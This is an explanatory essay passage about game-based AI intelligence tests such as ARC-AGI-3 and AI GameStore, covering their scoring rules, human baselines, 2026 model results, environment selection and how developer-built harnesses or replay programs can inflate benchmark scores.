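The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The picture changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

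The foundation's designers made 135 games for the test, avoiding letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were really different, they asked whether a single program, at most half as long as two separate programs combined, could solve both. This is a practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. Outside the tutorials, they rejected levels that a random player would complete more than once in 10,000 tries.

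Scores depend on how many actions an agent takes, with no limit on thinking time. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that takes 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%. The organisers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people, because finishing would then earn only 4%.

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. An agent that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. Using fewer actions than people earns a small bonus that can make up for a weaker level, but no game can score more than 100%.

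The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, out of ten members of the public who each tried the game once. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each game. Someone who gives up halfway gets nothing for the remaining levels, and someone who takes 50% more actions than the baseline scores 44%. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100%, and an agent that scores 60% may be ahead of many of them.

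### From 0.5% to 100%

The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. The best verified score in July was 7.8%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal report very fast progress after that.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
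|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it invented as it went along, and used these notes to plan its moves.

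The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the adapter's settings. People also remember what they were just thinking, so the adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with them. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions.

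Counting only actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 per game solved, or at most about $21 a game.

Programs running on limited hardware have also done well. In the foundation's competition, where programs play on such hardware without internet access, the winner scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard using an open-source language model, one graphics processor and nine hours of running time. Its agents tested guesses about each game's rules with a few actions at a time, and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. This is much closer to what the test's designers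 had hoped for than the approach that won a trial competition in 2025. That winner reached only 12.58%, mostly by learning which actions changed the picture and exploring until something worked.

### Newly made human games

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing agents on all the games people might design for one another, weighted by how likely people are to create and share them. They point out that a scheme like Legg and Hutter's gives most of the weight to games that nobody would build or enjoy. In their view, people invent games partly to prepare for life, so the whole range of human games requires nearly every human skill.

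The team couldn't collect games that don't exist yet, so it started with thousands of popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and chose 100 that a player could learn within a few minutes. A language model wrote a simplified copy of each game. A researcher then played the copy and asked the model for changes until it worked. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

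The team recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so each game's human score came from about eleven people. Seven language models that can process images also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused after each second of play while they chose their next moves. Including the pauses, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root, so a few huge scores can't hide many failures. The models got almost nowhere in 30% to 40% of the games, and the team counted those scores as 1% because a single zero would have made the whole average zero. A model that scored 27% in 65 games and 1% in the other 35 would average about 8.5%. If the team had set the minimum at 0.1%, the same model would average 3.8%. The average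 therefore depends heavily on the failures and on the arbitrary minimum score assigned to them.

The models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved. All seven models date from 2025, but newer ones would probably do much better, judging by results on ARC-AGI-3.

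Older tests used a fixed list of games. For years, researchers compared agents on the same 57 from Atari. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all of them, but it trained separately on each game, for what could amount to decades of play, and would have had to train again for a new one. Ying and colleagues instead keep 90 of their 100 games private and plan to add new ones continually, including variants that players invent, so developers can't prepare for a known list.

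### Room for agents unlike people

All these measures give graded scores, so they can show a machine improving from 0.5% to 81% when an imitation test might have recorded only failures. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency revealed that it was a machine, as full-strength Stockfish's did in chess, but here efficiency only raised its score.

The measures differ in how far above people an agent can score. Ying and colleagues count scores up to 100 times the human median. ARC-AGI-3 caps scores at 100%, so GPT-6.2 Astra and a later model twice as efficient would score the same. The foundation wants to measure the gap between AI and people, so a test has served its purpose once that gap closes. It is already developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether an agent can come up with new ideas.

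### Who chooses the environments

A test on unfamiliar environments still depends on which ones the designer picks. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the choice depends on a programming language. In the other tests, people choose the environments, and their choices can favour people. The ARC Prize Foundation tried out 414 candidate games and kept only those that at least two of ten people could finish. This excluded any game that was easy for machines but impossible for people, so the test was bound to show people ahead at first. Ying and colleagues used language models to help select and write their games, so games that those models could not describe or program are also missing.

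Human habits are also built into the games themselves. Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that people took far longer to finish a simple platform game when its ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognizable. Much of what looks like quick learning is knowledge players already had. ARC-AGI-3 removes familiar symbols but keeps objects, gravity and bouncing. Ying and colleagues keep nearly all the familiar elements, and many of their participants had presumably played similar games on their phones.

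Scores also depend on how a game is presented. *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games without instructions, rewrote five of ARC-AGI-3's public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, needed an average of 29 steps per level in these versions, compared with 47 for people. The copies were not exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. Still, part of the human lead evidently came from presenting the games as pictures, which people are used to and language models handle less well.

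### Practising for the test

The foundation published a program that scores 100% on all 25 of its public games by replaying recordings of people. The program works like a small version of Block's lookup machine, and the foundation released it to show that scores on public games prove nothing. The foundation keeps the other 110 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

Developers can also tailor the software around a model to one kind of game. Software from a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a version of one public game. On another game, which the team had not seen while building the software, the model scored 0% with or without it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and plan their moves inside it, and reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models. They gave any game that scored below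 80 to a stronger model and kept the better result, so the 99% does not measure first attempts. The foundation gives every model the same simple instructions for its official ranking and excludes software written for its games.

Private games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar games. By Chollet's definition, that practice is experience and should count against the model. A model's behaviour in the test can't show how much it has practised, and AI companies keep most of their training data secret. ARC-AGI-3 therefore records how many actions a model needs in a new game, but not how many similar games it has already played. A person who had practised on thousands of similar games would also need fewer actions than the foundation's testers, but nobody would conclude that the practice had made them more intelligent.

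Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what an agent does, not on where the ability comes from. Block's machine would therefore score the same as an agent whose responses it had copied. Anyone who agrees with Block that the machine is not intelligent has to reject the formula as a definition of intelligence.
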